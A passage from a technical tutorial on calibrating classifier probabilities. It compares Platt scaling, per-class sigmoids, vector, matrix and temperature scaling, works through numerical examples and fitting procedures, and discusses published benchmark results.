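The extra term can make the probability of a yes rise as the score falls. If the means stay at 2 and −2 and the classes stay equally common, but the yes scores have a standard deviation of 2 and the no scores one of 1, the formula becomes sigmoid(0.375·s² + 2.5·s + 0.81). As the score falls from high values, the probability drops to about 0.03 at a score of −3.3, then rises again, reaching one third at −6. This happens because the yes scores are more spread out, so they make up a growing share of the scores towards both extremes.

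Kweon's thesis uses the quadratic form for calibration in a chapter first published in 2022, although Berta and colleagues believed that nobody had done so before them. Kweon calibrated recommender systems, which score how well an item suits a user. In real datasets, a user likes at most about 10% of the items, and the rest are much more varied, so the two groups of scores probably differ in spread. A recommender should not rank a lower-scored item above a higher-scored one. Kweon therefore required 2c·s + a to be positive at both the lowest and the highest score, which makes the probability rise with the score throughout the range.

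The same difficulty affects a sigmoid for one class among many. Its "no" cases come from all the other classes, only some of which resemble the class in question. A single normal distribution with the same variance as the "yes" cases describes this mixture only roughly, so Platt's formula is an approximation, and how good it is has to be tested on data.

### Separate sigmoids or one softmax

With K classes, there are two ways to use K scales and K shifts. Per-class sigmoid calibration applies Platt's formula once for each class, against all the other classes together:

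q_k = sigmoid(a_k·s_k + b_k)

Here s_k is the log-odds of class k before the correction. Each q_k depends only on s_k, and a_k and b_k can be learned separately for each class.

Vector scaling instead passes all the scaled and shifted logits through one softmax:

p_k = exp(a_k·z_k + b_k) / Σ_j exp(a_j·z_j + b_j)

In this version, every probability depends on every logit. Raising one class's shift lowers the probabilities of all the others, so all 2K numbers have to be learned together.

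Multi-label tasks need a separate sigmoid for each label, because several labels can be right at once. Kweon's recommender is similar, since a user may like many items or none. It uses one function for all items instead of one for each, but a user's probabilities still don't have to add up to any particular total.

Vector scaling suits tasks in which exactly one class is right, because its output is always a complete set of probabilities. Separate sigmoids can serve such tasks too. They may even be more convenient when the only question is whether one particular class, such as a dangerous disease, passes its threshold. A system that needs the whole set of probabilities can divide each score by the total:

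p_k = q_k / (q_1 + … + q_K)

The right input for the sigmoids depends on the network. In a network that already uses a sigmoid for each label, the logit is the log-odds, so s_k = z_k. In a softmax network, the log-odds of a class also depend on the other logits:

s_k = log( p_k / (1 − p_k) ) = z_k − log Σ_{j≠k} exp(z_j)

A class's logit alone would be a poor substitute for its probability, which also depends on the other classes' logits. For example, the first class has a probability of 0.936 when the logits are 4, 1 and 0, but only 0.005 when they are 4, 9 and 8.

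A worked example shows how the versions differ. Take a softmax network with three classes and logits of 4, 1 and 0. For vector scaling, let the scales be 0.5, 0.8 and 1 and the shifts 0, 0.3 and −0.2. The new logits are

0.5·4 + 0 = 2, 0.8·1 + 0.3 = 1.1, 1·0 − 0.2 = −0.2

Their exponentials are 7.39, 3.00 and 0.82, and dividing each by the total of 11.21 gives the probabilities.

The separate sigmoids take as inputs the log-odds of the original probabilities. These log-odds are 2.69, −3.02 and −4.05. Scales of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and shifts of 0, 0.2 and 0 change them to 1.34, −1.61 and −2.83, and the sigmoid turns each into a score. The table also includes temperature scaling with T = 2, which halves every logit.

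| Method | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original softmax | 0.936 | 0.047 | 0.017 | 1 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.736 | 0.164 | 0.100 | 1 |
| Vector scaling | 0.659 | 0.268 | 0.073 | 1 |
| Separate sigmoids | 0.793 | 0.166 | 0.056 | 1.015 |
| Separate sigmoids, divided by their sum | 0.781 | 0.164 | 0.055 | 1 |

All the corrections make the network less confident in class 1. Under vector scaling, class 2 rises from 0.047 to 0.268, but most of this rise comes from class 1's scale. If class 2 had kept a scale of 1 and a shift of 0, its probability would still have risen to 0.249, because halving the logit of class 1 frees probability for the others. The scale and shift of a class under vector scaling therefore don't describe what happens to that class alone. They can be read only in comparison with those of another class:

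log(p_j / p_k) = (a_j·z_j + b_j) − (a_k·z_k + b_k)

With separate sigmoids, a class's scale and shift affect only that class's score until the scores are divided by their sum. Up to that point, a positive scale also keeps all inputs in the same order by that score.

### How dividing by the sum can spoil calibration

In the example, the separate scores add up to 1.015, so dividing by their total hardly changes them. The total can be much further from 1 on other inputs, even if every class is calibrated. Calibration makes the average score for each class equal the share of cases in that class. Those shares add up to 1, so calibration only guarantees that the total is 1 on average.

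Suppose that a network with one sigmoid per class scores 200 photographs, each showing exactly one animal.

| Photographs | Scores for cat, dog, fox | Sum | Scores after division | True cats, dogs, foxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.33, 0.50, 0.17 | 30, 60, 10 |
| Other 100 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 50, 20, 30 |

Before the division, the scores for every class are calibrated. The cat score is 0.4 for all 200 photographs, and 80 of them show cats. The fox score is 0.2 for all of them, and 40 show foxes. The dog score is 0.6 for the photographs of which 60% show dogs, and 0.2 for those of which 20% do. The division lowers the dog score of 0.6 to 0.50 and raises the dog score of 0.2 to 0.25, so neither matches the share of dogs. This is why Kull et al. and Silva Filho et al. warn that calibrated one-against-the-rest scores may lose their calibration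 when a system rescales them to sum to 1.

Dividing by the sum also improves the cat score, which was the same for all photographs before the division and is higher afterwards for the group with more cats. The Brier score across all three classes improves by about 0.01. So the division is reasonable for someone who needs a complete set of probabilities, but harmful for someone who relies on the dog score alone.

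### Constants that cancel and constants that don't

In vector scaling, adding the same constant to every shift doesn't change the probabilities, because the constant cancels in the softmax. Shifts of 0, 0.3 and −0.2 give the same probabilities as shifts of 5, 5.3 and 4.8, so only the differences between shifts matter. With separate sigmoids, the constant does not cancel, and adding 1 to every shift in the worked example raises the scores to 0.912, 0.352 and 0.138, which total 1.40.

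Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the output of the ordinary softmax, but vector scaling multiplies that constant by a different scale for each class. If every logit rises by 10, the scaled logits in the example rise by 5, 8 and 10, which favours class 3. The following table applies the same scales and shifts to four inputs, all of which the ordinary softmax turns into 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017.

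| Input to vector scaling | Values | Resulting probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 4, 1, 0 | 0.659, 0.268, 0.073 |
| Logits plus 10 | 14, 11, 10 | 0.039, 0.319, 0.642 |
| Logits minus their mean | 2.33, −0.67, −1.67 | 0.772, 0.190, 0.037 |
| Logarithms of the probabilities | −0.07, −3.07, −4.07 | 0.881, 0.106, 0.013 |

Adding 10 to every logit even changes the predicted class. A frozen network always produces the same logits for the same input, so this causes no trouble as long as the scales and shifts are applied to the same kind of scores they were learned from. But scales and shifts learned from logits do not work on log-probabilities, even though the two differ only by a constant for each input. Someone who receives only probabilities from a model has to learn the correction from the logarithms of those probabilities.

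Kull and colleagues point out that converting logits to probabilities loses information about their overall level. For example, logits of 4, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 14, 11 and 10. The level may or may not help predict how likely the network is to be right, but temperature scaling cannot use it. A constant added to every logit is multiplied by the same number for every class, so it still cancels when the scaled logits are converted to probabilities. Mattei and Loureiro confirm that temperature scaling gives identical results with logits and log-probabilities.

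With two classes, the choice of input decides which older method vector scaling turns into. If the logits have their mean subtracted, one is always the negative of the other, and the formula reduces to Platt scaling. With log-probabilities, it becomes

p_new = sigmoid( a_1·log p − a_2·log(1 − p) + b )

where b is the difference between the two shifts. This is beta calibration, a method with three parameters. It can treat probabilities near 0 differently from those near 1, and it reduces to Platt scaling on the log-odds when a_1 = a_2.

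### From one parameter to a full matrix

Temperature scaling, vector scaling and matrix scaling form a ladder. Each multiplies the logits by something, possibly adds something, and applies a softmax:

- temperature scaling: softmax(z / T)
- vector scaling: softmax of a_k·z_k + b_k
- matrix scaling: softmax(Wz + b), where W has K rows and K columns

Vector scaling becomes temperature scaling when all its scales equal 1/T and all its shifts are equal. Matrix scaling becomes vector scaling when every off-diagonal entry of W is zero. Vector scaling can therefore reproduce temperature scaling, and matrix scaling can reproduce both, but each more general method has more parameters.

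| Number of classes | Temperature scaling (1) | Vector scaling (2K) | Matrix scaling (K(K+1)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 110 |
| 100 | 1 | 200 | 10,100 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1,001,000 |

These counts include some redundancy. For example, adding the same constant to every class's shift doesn't change the softmax probabilities. Separate sigmoids also have 2K parameters, but they aren't part of this sequence of methods because they don't share a softmax.

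A single temperature changes how spread out the probabilities are. Dividing the logits by a temperature T above 1 makes every prediction less certain, and as T grows, all classes approach the same probability. Mattei and Loureiro show that among all sets of probabilities with the same entropy (a measure of uncertainty), the rescaled one is closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are). But a single temperature cannot make a network less confident about cats and more confident about dogs.

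Vector scaling cannot correct confusion between particular pairs of classes, because the logit of one class never affects the balance between two others. Kull and colleagues give an example from photographs of house numbers, where they used matrix scaling on log-probabilities, which they call Dirichlet calibration. The fitted matrix raised the probability of the digit 2 whenever the network gave a high probability to 8, and the number of 2s mistaken for 8s fell by 26. Vector scaling could have made 2 more likely or 8 less likely, but either change would also have altered how that digit compared with the remaining eight digits.

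The derivation from normal distributions shows when each method is exactly right. Berta and colleagues prove that matrix scaling suffices if the logits follow a multivariate normal distribution within each class, with the same variances and correlations in every class. For vector scaling, an input's true class must also leave a simpler trace. Suppose that the K logits vary independently of one another, and that belonging to class k raises the average of the k-th logit by d_k and leaves the others unchanged. If that logit has variance v_k, Bayes' rule gives vector scaling with

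a_k = d_k / v_k

The ratio d_k/v_k has the same form as the one in Platt's formula, the distance between two means divided by the variance. If foxes raise the dog logit as well as the fox logit, the assumption fails, and the correction needs off-diagonal entries. Temperature scaling also requires d_k/v_k to be the same for all classes and the shifts to be equal.

If the variances or correlations differ between classes, even matrix scaling is only approximate, because the exact correction then contains squares and products of logits, as in the two-class case. A full version has K³ + K² + K parameters, just over a billion for a thousand classes, and Berta and colleagues did not try to fit it.

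### When the predicted class changes

Temperature scaling divides all logits by the same positive number, so the largest logit stays the largest, and the network's answers and accuracy don't change. Unequal scales can change the answer, even with two classes. For example, logits of 3 and 2.5 give the first class a probability of 0.62. Scales of 0.5 and 1, with no shifts, turn them into 1.5 and 2.5, which lowers that probability to 0.27 and changes the answer to the second class. Unequal shifts can also change the answer. With two classes, adding 0.8 to the second logit reverses every answer in which the first class led by less than 0.8.

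Mattei and Loureiro prove that this is unavoidable. Their theorem concerns any correction of the form Wz + b. If the largest entry of Wz + b belongs to the same class as the largest entry of z, for every possible set of logits z, then

W = β·I + 1αᵀ and b = γ·1, with β > 0

Here I is the identity matrix, 1 is a column of ones, α is any list of K numbers and γ is any single number. Multiplying out gives

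Wz + b = β·z + (αᵀz + γ)·1

The second term adds the same amount to every class, so it doesn't change the softmax output. The output is therefore softmax(β·z), which is temperature scaling with T = 1/β. So any linear correction that never changes the predicted class is equivalent to temperature scaling, whatever its matrix.

For vector scaling, ties between logits are enough to prove the result. When all logits are 0, no class leads, and the corrected logits are the shifts. If one shift were larger than the others, its class would win, so all the shifts must be equal. When all logits are 1, the corrected logits are a_k + b_k, which must also tie, so all the scales must be equal too. The argument does not depend on exact ties, because a correction that favored one class in a tie would also put that class ahead when another had a tiny lead.

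The proof for a full matrix uses ties between classes. If the logits of classes i and k are 1 and all others are 0, then i and k tie for the lead. They must still tie when the logit of a third class j is also raised to 1, so the logit of j must add the same amount to both. This holds for every i and k, so each logit affects all the other classes equally. A tie between all K classes then shows that each logit has the same extra effect β on its own class.

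The theorem covers every possible set of logits, but a real network produces only some of them. Scales of 0.9 and 1 might leave every answer on a given test set unchanged if no two classes ever have close logits. Mattei and Loureiro also state the result for corrections based on log-probabilities, but with two classes it holds only for raw logits. For any two positive scales a_1 and a_2, setting each shift to b_k = a_k·log 2 gives corrected log-probabilities of a_1·log(2p) and a_2·log(2(1 − p)), where p is the first class's probability. Whichever class has a probability above one half gets a positive value and the other gets a negative one, so the answer never changes, even if the scales differ.

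Changing a network's answer can improve accuracy. In the earlier example of a network with a calibrated top answer, only 20 of the 100 photographs it called "cat" showed cats, while 40 showed dogs and 40 showed foxes. Any correction that brings the scores close to these frequencies must change the answer from "cat" to "dog" or "fox", which would double accuracy on those photographs. Temperature scaling cannot make this change. But scales and shifts learned from few examples can also make correct answers wrong, which is why Mattei and Loureiro prefer temperature scaling to matrix scaling for classifiers that are already very accurate.

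The theorem also implies that a method must be nonlinear to be more flexible than temperature scaling without changing any of the network's answers. One existing approach trains a small neural network to choose a separate temperature for each input, and another mixes the outputs produced at several temperatures.

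## How are the parameters learned from held-out data?

Fitting the scales and shifts takes little computation compared with training the network, because the network runs only once on each calibration example. The procedure has five steps.

1. Freeze the network and switch off anything random in it, such as dropout, which disables parts of a network at random during training.
2. Run the network on the calibration set and store the logits and the true label of each example.
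3. Start with a scale of 1 and a shift of 0 for every class, and adjust these numbers until the log loss on the stored examples stops falling.
4. Apply the correction to a third set of labelled examples, the test set, and compare its log loss and calibration there with those of the original scores.
5. If the correction helps, apply it to every new set of logits that the network produces.

For 5,000 examples and 1,000 classes, the stored logits take up about 20 megabytes, so an ordinary laptop can do the fitting.

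### The loss and its slopes

Take one class and its sigmoid. Let s_i be the score of example i, let y_i be 1 if the example belongs to the class and 0 if it does not, and let p_i = sigmoid(a·s_i + b). The log loss over n examples is

L(a, b) = −(1/n) Σ_i [ y_i·log p_i + (1 − y_i)·log(1 − p_i) ]

Writing u_i for a·s_i + b, the loss on one example simplifies to log(1 + exp(u_i)) − y_i·u_i. Its slope with respect to u_i is p_i − y_i, the predicted probability minus the outcome. The slopes with respect to the two parameters follow from the chain rule:

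∂L/∂a = (1/n) Σ_i (p_i − y_i)·s_i

∂L/∂b = (1/n) Σ_i (p_i − y_i)

The problem is convex, which means that the loss has no false valleys where a solver could get stuck. If a changes at rate α and b at rate β, the curvature of the loss in that direction is

(1/n) Σ_i p_i·(1 − p_i)·(α·s_i + β)²

No term in this sum can be negative, so the sum is zero only if α·s_i + β is zero for every example, which requires all the scores to be equal. Lin, Lin and Weng prove the same result in a different way in *A Note on Platt’s Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*.

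At the minimum, both slopes are zero. For the shift, this means the predicted probabilities add up to the number of cases that belong to the class, so the average probability equals the class's frequency in the calibration set. The scikit-learn user guide calls this the balance property. For the scale, it means Σ p_i·s_i = Σ y_i·s_i. If probabilities were still too high for high scores and too low for low scores, the left side would be larger than the right, and a smaller scale would reduce the loss. These two conditions do not guarantee calibration at every score.

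The slopes of the vector scaling loss have the same form, with the softmax probability p_k in place of the sigmoid and the logit z_k in place of the score. This loss is also convex, and at its minimum the average probability of each class equals that class's frequency in the held-out data.

Temperature scaling has no shifts, so it does not guarantee that the average predicted probability of each class matches the class's frequency in the calibration set. Mattei and Loureiro show that the best temperature satisfies a single condition, which is that the average log loss on the calibration set equals the loss expected if the corrected probabilities were true.

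### A worked example with 200 cases

Suppose that the calibration set contains 100 cases with a score of 3, of which 80 are positive, and 100 cases with a score of −1, of which 20 are positive. With two scores and two parameters, the correction can match both frequencies exactly. The log-odds of 0.8 are log 4 = 1.386 and those of 0.2 are −1.386, so

3a + b = 1.386

−a + b = −1.386

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 4a = 2.773. The scale is therefore 0.693 and the shift −0.693. The table also shows the best fit without a shift.

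| | Original score | Scale only | Scale and shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.585 | 0.693 |
| b | 0 | 0 | −0.693 |
| Probability at score 3 (80% positive) | 0.953 | 0.853 | 0.800 |
| Probability at score −1 (20% positive) | 0.269 | 0.358 | 0.200 |
| Average probability (50% positive) | 0.611 | 0.605 | 0.500 |
| Log loss | 0.581 | 0.535 | 0.500 |

The original scores are too high in both groups. A scale alone can only move both probabilities towards 0.5, which improves the first group's estimate and worsens the second's. The shift lowers both probabilities. The remaining loss of 0.500 is refinement error, because the score cannot separate positive from negative cases within each group.

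Calibration changes the probability for a new case with a score of 1 from 0.73 to 0.50. No calibration case had that score, so the new probability depends on the assumption that a sigmoid is the right curve between the two groups.

### Finding the minimum reliably

Newton's method is a natural choice for two parameters. It approximates the loss around the current values with a quadratic function that has the same slopes and curvature, then moves to the minimum of that function. This step can overshoot. In the example, the first step from a = 1 and b = 0 leads to a = 0.24 and b = −1.11, which raises the loss to 0.662. Taking half that step instead lowers the loss to 0.502.

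Lin and colleagues recommend this method with backtracking, which keeps halving a step until the loss falls enough. They prove that it always converges for Platt scaling. They start with a scale of zero and a shift that roughly reproduces the class's frequency. In the example, the first full step from there reaches a = 0.6 and b = −0.6, where the loss is 0.503.

Their method replaced the pseudo-code that Platt had published, which had several faults. It computed the total loss with one leftover target value in place of each example's own. Its rule for choosing step sizes came with no guarantee of convergence. It also calculated 1 − p by subtraction, which fails when p is very close to 1. If a·s + b = 64, the true value of 1 − p is about 10⁻²⁸, but a computer working in double precision returns zero, and the logarithm of zero is infinite. Platt's code substituted −200 for that logarithm. Lin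 and colleagues avoid the subtraction by using one of two equivalent formulas for the loss on an example with target t:

(1 − t)·u + log(1 + exp(−u)) if u ≥ 0

−t·u + log(1 + exp(u)) if u < 0

In both cases the exponential is at most 1, so it cannot overflow.

The comparison used 110 fitting problems from each of two datasets, with the error in Platt's total corrected. On the first dataset, both methods reached the same loss. On the second, Platt's code averaged 589 overflow errors per problem and ended with a slightly higher loss than the other method, 158.6 against 157.8 (summed over examples).

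Even temperature scaling, which has only one parameter, can be fitted badly by software. Berta and colleagues tested several implementations in 1,365 experiments on tabular data. The original code by Guo and colleagues increased the test log loss by 0.028 on average, while another implementation reduced it by 0.015. The original code had a convergence problem, which its developers fixed after Berta and colleagues reported it, but older copies may still have it.

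*Rethinking Early Stopping* found that most existing programs search for T, although the loss is convex only in 1/T, and that the solver's step size sometimes led to poor results. It recommends bisection instead. Convexity in 1/T means that the slope of the loss changes sign only once, so a program can locate the change by halving an interval that contains it about thirty times.

A user can detect a fit that stopped too early without knowing how the solver works. The starting values leave the scores unchanged, so a finished fit without penalties can't have a higher log loss on the calibration set than the original scores. If the correction includes shifts, the average predicted probability of each class should also match that class's frequency in the calibration set.

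### Softened targets for rare classes

Platt did not fit the sigmoid to outcomes of exactly 1 and 0. With N₊ positive and N₋ negative cases, he replaced them with

(N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) for positive cases

1/(N₋ + 2) for negative cases

The first formula is an old rule for estimating a probability from a run of successes. If every probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible beforehand and all N cases are positive, the probability that the next case is positive is (N + 1)/(N + 2). The target is therefore 101/102, or about 0.990, with 100 positive cases, and 5/6, or about 0.833, with four.

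The targets make little difference when the class is common and its scores overlap with those of other classes. In the example with 200 cases, they change the scale from 0.693 to 0.675. They matter most when a class has few positive cases and these all score higher than the negative cases. Suppose the calibration set has 1,000 cases, and all positive cases score 3 and all negative cases score −1.

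| Positive cases | Target for positive cases | Target for negative cases | a | b | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.0011 | 2.85 | −3.95 | 0.1000 |
| 4 | 0.833 | 0.0010 | 2.13 | −4.78 | 0.0043 |

With targets of 1 and 0, both fits would push the probability at a score of 3 towards 1. The softened targets keep it at 0.83, since four cases are only weak evidence for certainty.

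The drawback of this caution is that the average probability now matches the average target rather than the class's true frequency. For the class with four positive cases, it is 0.0043 instead of 0.0040, about 8% too high. With a thousand classes and five calibration examples of each, the average for every class would be almost 6% too high, so the separate scores would add up to about 1.06 on average before any division by their sum.

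### Perfect separation and perfect accuracy

With targets of 0 and 1, the loss has no minimum for a perfectly separated class. Increasing the scale and adjusting the shift to match always reduces the loss, as increasing a network's logits does during training, and the fitted sigmoid approaches a step from 0 to 1. Lin and colleagues prove that softened targets prevent this, because when a target lies between 0 and 1, the loss grows without limit as the predicted probability approaches 0 or 1.

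In temperature scaling, if the network classifies every calibration example correctly, the best temperature is zero, which makes every answer certain. Mattei and Loureiro prove that a single misclassified example is enough to give the loss a unique minimum. If there are no errors, the network may be perfect, but they consider it more likely that the calibration set is too small. A network with 98% accuracy has a 36% chance of making no errors on 50 examples.

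Per-class corrections have the problem more often, because a network can make many errors overall and still separate one rare class perfectly. Vector scaling fails similarly when a class is missing from the calibration set. Lowering that class's shift always reduces the loss, so its probability goes to zero for every input.

There are several remedies besides softened targets:

- **Smoothing the output.** *Rethinking Early Stopping* mixes the corrected probabilities with equal probabilities for all classes, giving the equal probabilities a weight of 1/(n + 1) for n calibration examples. With 50 examples and ten classes, no confidence can exceed 0.982.
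- **Capping the scale.** Mattei and Loureiro suggest requiring T to be at least 1, so that the correction can never raise confidence. This also prevents it from helping underconfident networks such as ConvNeXt.
- **Adding a penalty.** A term such as λ·(a − 1)² + λ·b² grows without limit as the parameters move away from 1 and 0, so the total always has a minimum. The penalty can also differ between groups of parameters.

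A cap on the scale suits temperature scaling better than a sigmoid for a rare class. In the example with four positive cases among 1,000, capping the scale at 1 gives a shift of −4.68. The shift must be that low to keep the probabilities for the 996 negative cases near zero, but it also lowers the probability at a score of 3 to 0.16, even though all four cases with that score were positive.

### When labelled data are scarce

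Reusing the network's training examples for calibration can cause the same failure, since the network may make no errors on them. Mattei and Loureiro note that Platt softened his targets partly because he was fitting the sigmoid on training data. Softening the targets makes this failure less severe, but it doesn't measure how often the network is wrong on new inputs.

Cross-validation uses every labelled example for both training and calibration. By default, scikit-learn's *CalibratedClassifierCV* divides the data into five parts. It trains a model on four parts, fits a calibrator to that model's scores on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used once for calibration. The final prediction averages the probabilities of the five calibrated models. Another setting pools the held-out scores of the five models, fits one calibrator to them and applies it to a single model trained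 on all the data. According to the user guide, averaging gives slightly better accuracy, while the single model is smaller and faster. The single model is trained on more data than each of the five models used to fit its calibrator, so the calibrator matches it only approximately.

Rare classes can disrupt this too. If a class is missing from the four training parts, the model trained on them gives it a probability of zero, which lowers the average. If it is missing from the fifth part, its sigmoid is fitted without any positive examples. All the softened targets are then equal, so the best scale is zero and every input gets the same probability for that class. The tool will not run if any class has fewer examples than there are parts.

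For a large network, five extra training runs are rarely practical. Practitioners usually freeze the network instead, and scikit-learn then uses all the data it receives to fit the calibrator. Cross-validation can still help, for example in choosing the strength of a penalty, because it only has to refit the small correction. *Rethinking Early Stopping* used the loss after temperature scaling to decide which stage of training to keep. It found that fitting and evaluating the temperature on the same held-out examples estimated that loss as well as five-fold cross-validation did. The paper suggests that this may be because temperature scaling has only one parameter, so the finding probably does not apply to a correction with 2,000.

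### Probabilities, logits and infinities

Storing logits avoids the loss of precision that can occur when storing probabilities. For example, if two classes have logits of 20 and 0, the second has a probability of about two in a billion, and the first class's probability rounds to exactly 1 in the common 32-bit format. The first class's log-odds are 20, but computing them from the rounded probability gives infinity.

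Some models provide only probabilities, and a few of these may be exactly zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and no scale can make it finite. Berta and colleagues replace it with the logarithm of the smallest normal 32-bit floating-point number, about −87. For temperature scaling, scikit-learn adds 10⁻¹² to every probability before taking the logarithm, so the lowest value is about −28. If one of 1,000 calibration examples has a probability of zero for its true class, that example adds 0.087 to the average log loss before scaling under the first rule and 0.028 under the second, so the first rule pushes the temperature up more strongly.

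Such cases seem to matter little overall. In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues fitted temperature, vector and matrix scaling to both log-probabilities and raw logits in 28 image experiments, and log-probabilities were never significantly worse.

Using the probabilities themselves is a more serious mistake, because they are nearly equal for highly confident answers. The log-odds of 0.99 and 0.999 are 4.6 and 6.9, but the probabilities differ by only 0.009. The sigmoid from the earlier example, which lowers 0.99 to 0.94, gives 0.999 almost the same value. A system that relies on the difference between a 1% and a 0.1% risk of error would lose nearly all of it.

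### What scikit-learn does with several classes

As of July 2026, scikit-learn's calibration code (*sklearn/calibration.py*) offers per-class sigmoids, isotonic regression and, since version 1.8, temperature scaling. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function to each class. The code does not offer vector scaling.

With the "sigmoid" method and three or more classes, the library fits one sigmoid for each class against all the others, using Platt's softened targets. It then divides the results by their sum. If every sigmoid returns zero, all classes get equal probabilities. Users cannot turn the division off, so they can get the undivided score for a class only from the fitted sigmoid inside the object. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability after the division, which can differ from the network's original answer.

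The sigmoids' input depends on how the user has connected the network to the library. The library first looks for a method called "decision_function", which returns raw scores. If there is none, it uses the probabilities without converting them to log-odds. For a softmax network, the input should be the log-odds of each class rather than its logit, so the user should compute the log-odds from the logits and supply them through "decision_function".

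The "temperature" method accepts either logits or probabilities. If the numbers for each input lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, it treats them as probabilities and takes their logarithms. It doesn't use smoothing and allows 1/T to rise to about 22,000, so if the calibration set contains no errors, it can assign full confidence to almost every answer.

The library also follows Platt in writing the sigmoid as 1/(1 + exp(A·s + B)), so the A and B it stores have the opposite signs to a and b. For the 200 cases in the worked example, it would store A = −0.675 and B = 0.675. A negative A is normal and means that higher scores lead to higher probabilities.

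## When do per-class parameters beat a single temperature?

In 2017, Guo and colleagues tested the main calibration methods on 19 pairs of network and dataset. Temperature scaling usually did best, as it did for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100.

| Method | Parameters | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 16.53% |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1.26% |
| Vector scaling | 200 | 1.32% |
| Matrix scaling | 10,100 | 25.49% |

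Vector scaling had a lower ECE than temperature scaling in only three of the 19 cases and tied in one. It also learned nearly the same scale for every class, so it added little to what a single temperature does. Guo and colleagues concluded that miscalibration is "intrinsically low dimensional". On this view, a network's logits are too large by roughly one common factor, so extra parameters have almost nothing left to correct.

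Matrix scaling had too many parameters for its calibration set of 5,000 images, which held about one image for every two parameters. A correction this flexible can fit its calibration images almost perfectly, and the log loss then keeps falling as the matrix entries grow, just as it keeps falling during training as the logits grow. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 40,200 parameters and 2,897 calibration images, matrix scaling raised the ECE from 9.19% to 21.13%. Guo and colleagues predicted that any correction with tens of thousands of parameters would overfit a small calibration set, even with regularisation.

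Two features of the comparison favoured a single temperature. The ECE pools the top answers of all classes, so overconfidence in one class can cancel underconfidence in another. The CIFAR datasets also contain the same number of images of each class, so the shifts were less useful, because part of their purpose is to correct for how common each class is.

### Errors that cancel in the pooled average

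Kull and colleagues recalibrated 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Vector scaling had a lower per-class expected calibration error (ECE) than temperature scaling on 11 of the networks and a lower log loss on 10.

| Network and dataset | No correction | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.198 | 0.171 | 0.057 |
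| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.095 | 0.048 | 0.032 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.473 | 0.385 | 0.203 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 0.416 | 0.201 | 0.194 |
| DenseNet-40, CIFAR-100 | 0.470 | 0.187 | 0.189 |

Kull and colleagues define per-class ECE as an average over classes, but these values must be sums, because an average over 100 classes cannot exceed 0.02. ResNet-110's remaining error after temperature scaling is therefore about 0.002 per class.

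After temperature scaling, the wide ResNet's scores for two of the ten classes were wrong in opposite directions, so any change of temperature that helped one would have hurt the other. Dirichlet calibration, which is matrix scaling on log-probabilities, cut the ECE of one of these classes from 0.0098 to 0.0033.

Vector scaling helped most on LeNet, a small network from 1998, and helped little or not at all on the deeper networks on CIFAR-100. This is probably because LeNet's logits were not far too large, so most of its error was specific to particular classes. In the deeper networks, most of the error comes from logits that are too large by a factor common to all classes, as Guo and colleagues had proposed.

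Their prediction about large corrections turned out to be too pessimistic. Kull and colleagues added two penalties to the log loss of matrix scaling:

λ · (average squared off-diagonal entry of W) + μ · (average squared shift)

The penalties don't apply to the diagonal entries, which are the class scales. Kull and colleagues chose λ and μ by cross-validation on the calibration set. With these penalties, matrix scaling had a lower log loss than temperature scaling on five of the six CIFAR-100 networks, despite its 10,100 parameters. To see whether the off-diagonal entries mattered, they set them to zero after fitting. This changed almost nothing on six of the 14 networks and made the log loss significantly worse on the other eight.

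A single temperature corrects less of the error outside deep learning. Kull and colleagues also tested 11 other kinds of classifier, such as decision trees and naive Bayes, on 21 small datasets. They ranked eight corrections and the uncorrected scores from 1 (best) to 9 by log loss. Temperature scaling had an average rank of 5.66, vector scaling 4.38, and beta calibration applied to each class separately 4.21. Dirichlet calibration with a simple penalty on all its parameters had the best average rank, 2.73.

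### The price of two parameters per class

Every additional parameter can correct a real error, but it also fits some of the noise in the calibration set. A standard approximation in statistics, the one behind the Akaike information criterion, puts the cost of this noise at about 1/(2n) in log loss on new data for each parameter fitted to n examples. Vector scaling has 2K parameters, so its cost is about

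2K / (2n) = K / n

This is 1 divided by the average number of calibration examples per class. The number of examples also limits how precisely a single class's shift can be estimated, because with m examples of the class, the shift's standard error is at least about 1/√m.

| Dataset and calibration set | Examples per class | Cost of vector scaling in log loss | Smallest standard error of a shift |
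|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 images | 500 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-100, 5,000 images | 50 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| ImageNet, 25,000 images | 25 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

A shift that is 0.20 too high multiplies the predicted odds of its class by 1.22. Vector scaling beats a single temperature only if class-specific errors harm calibration more than the noise it adds.

*Structured Matrix Scaling*, by Berta and colleagues, reports results that fit this estimate well. The table shows how much each correction changed the log loss on test images, so a negative number is an improvement.

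| Network and dataset | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling | Vector scaling with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | −0.023 | −0.076 | −0.073 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | −0.134 | −0.266 | −0.219 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | −0.602 | −0.598 | −0.608 |
| DenseNet-161, ImageNet | −0.035 | +0.007 | −0.037 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | −0.047 | −0.015 | −0.049 |

On ImageNet, plain vector scaling was worse than temperature scaling by 0.042 for DenseNet-161 and by 0.032 for ResNet-152. Noise alone is estimated to make it worse by 0.04, so correcting the classes separately gained little or nothing. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, vector scaling was worse by only 0.004. The estimated harm from noise there is 0.02, so the class-specific corrections gained about 0.016. For LeNet, the gain from these corrections was several times the harm from noise.

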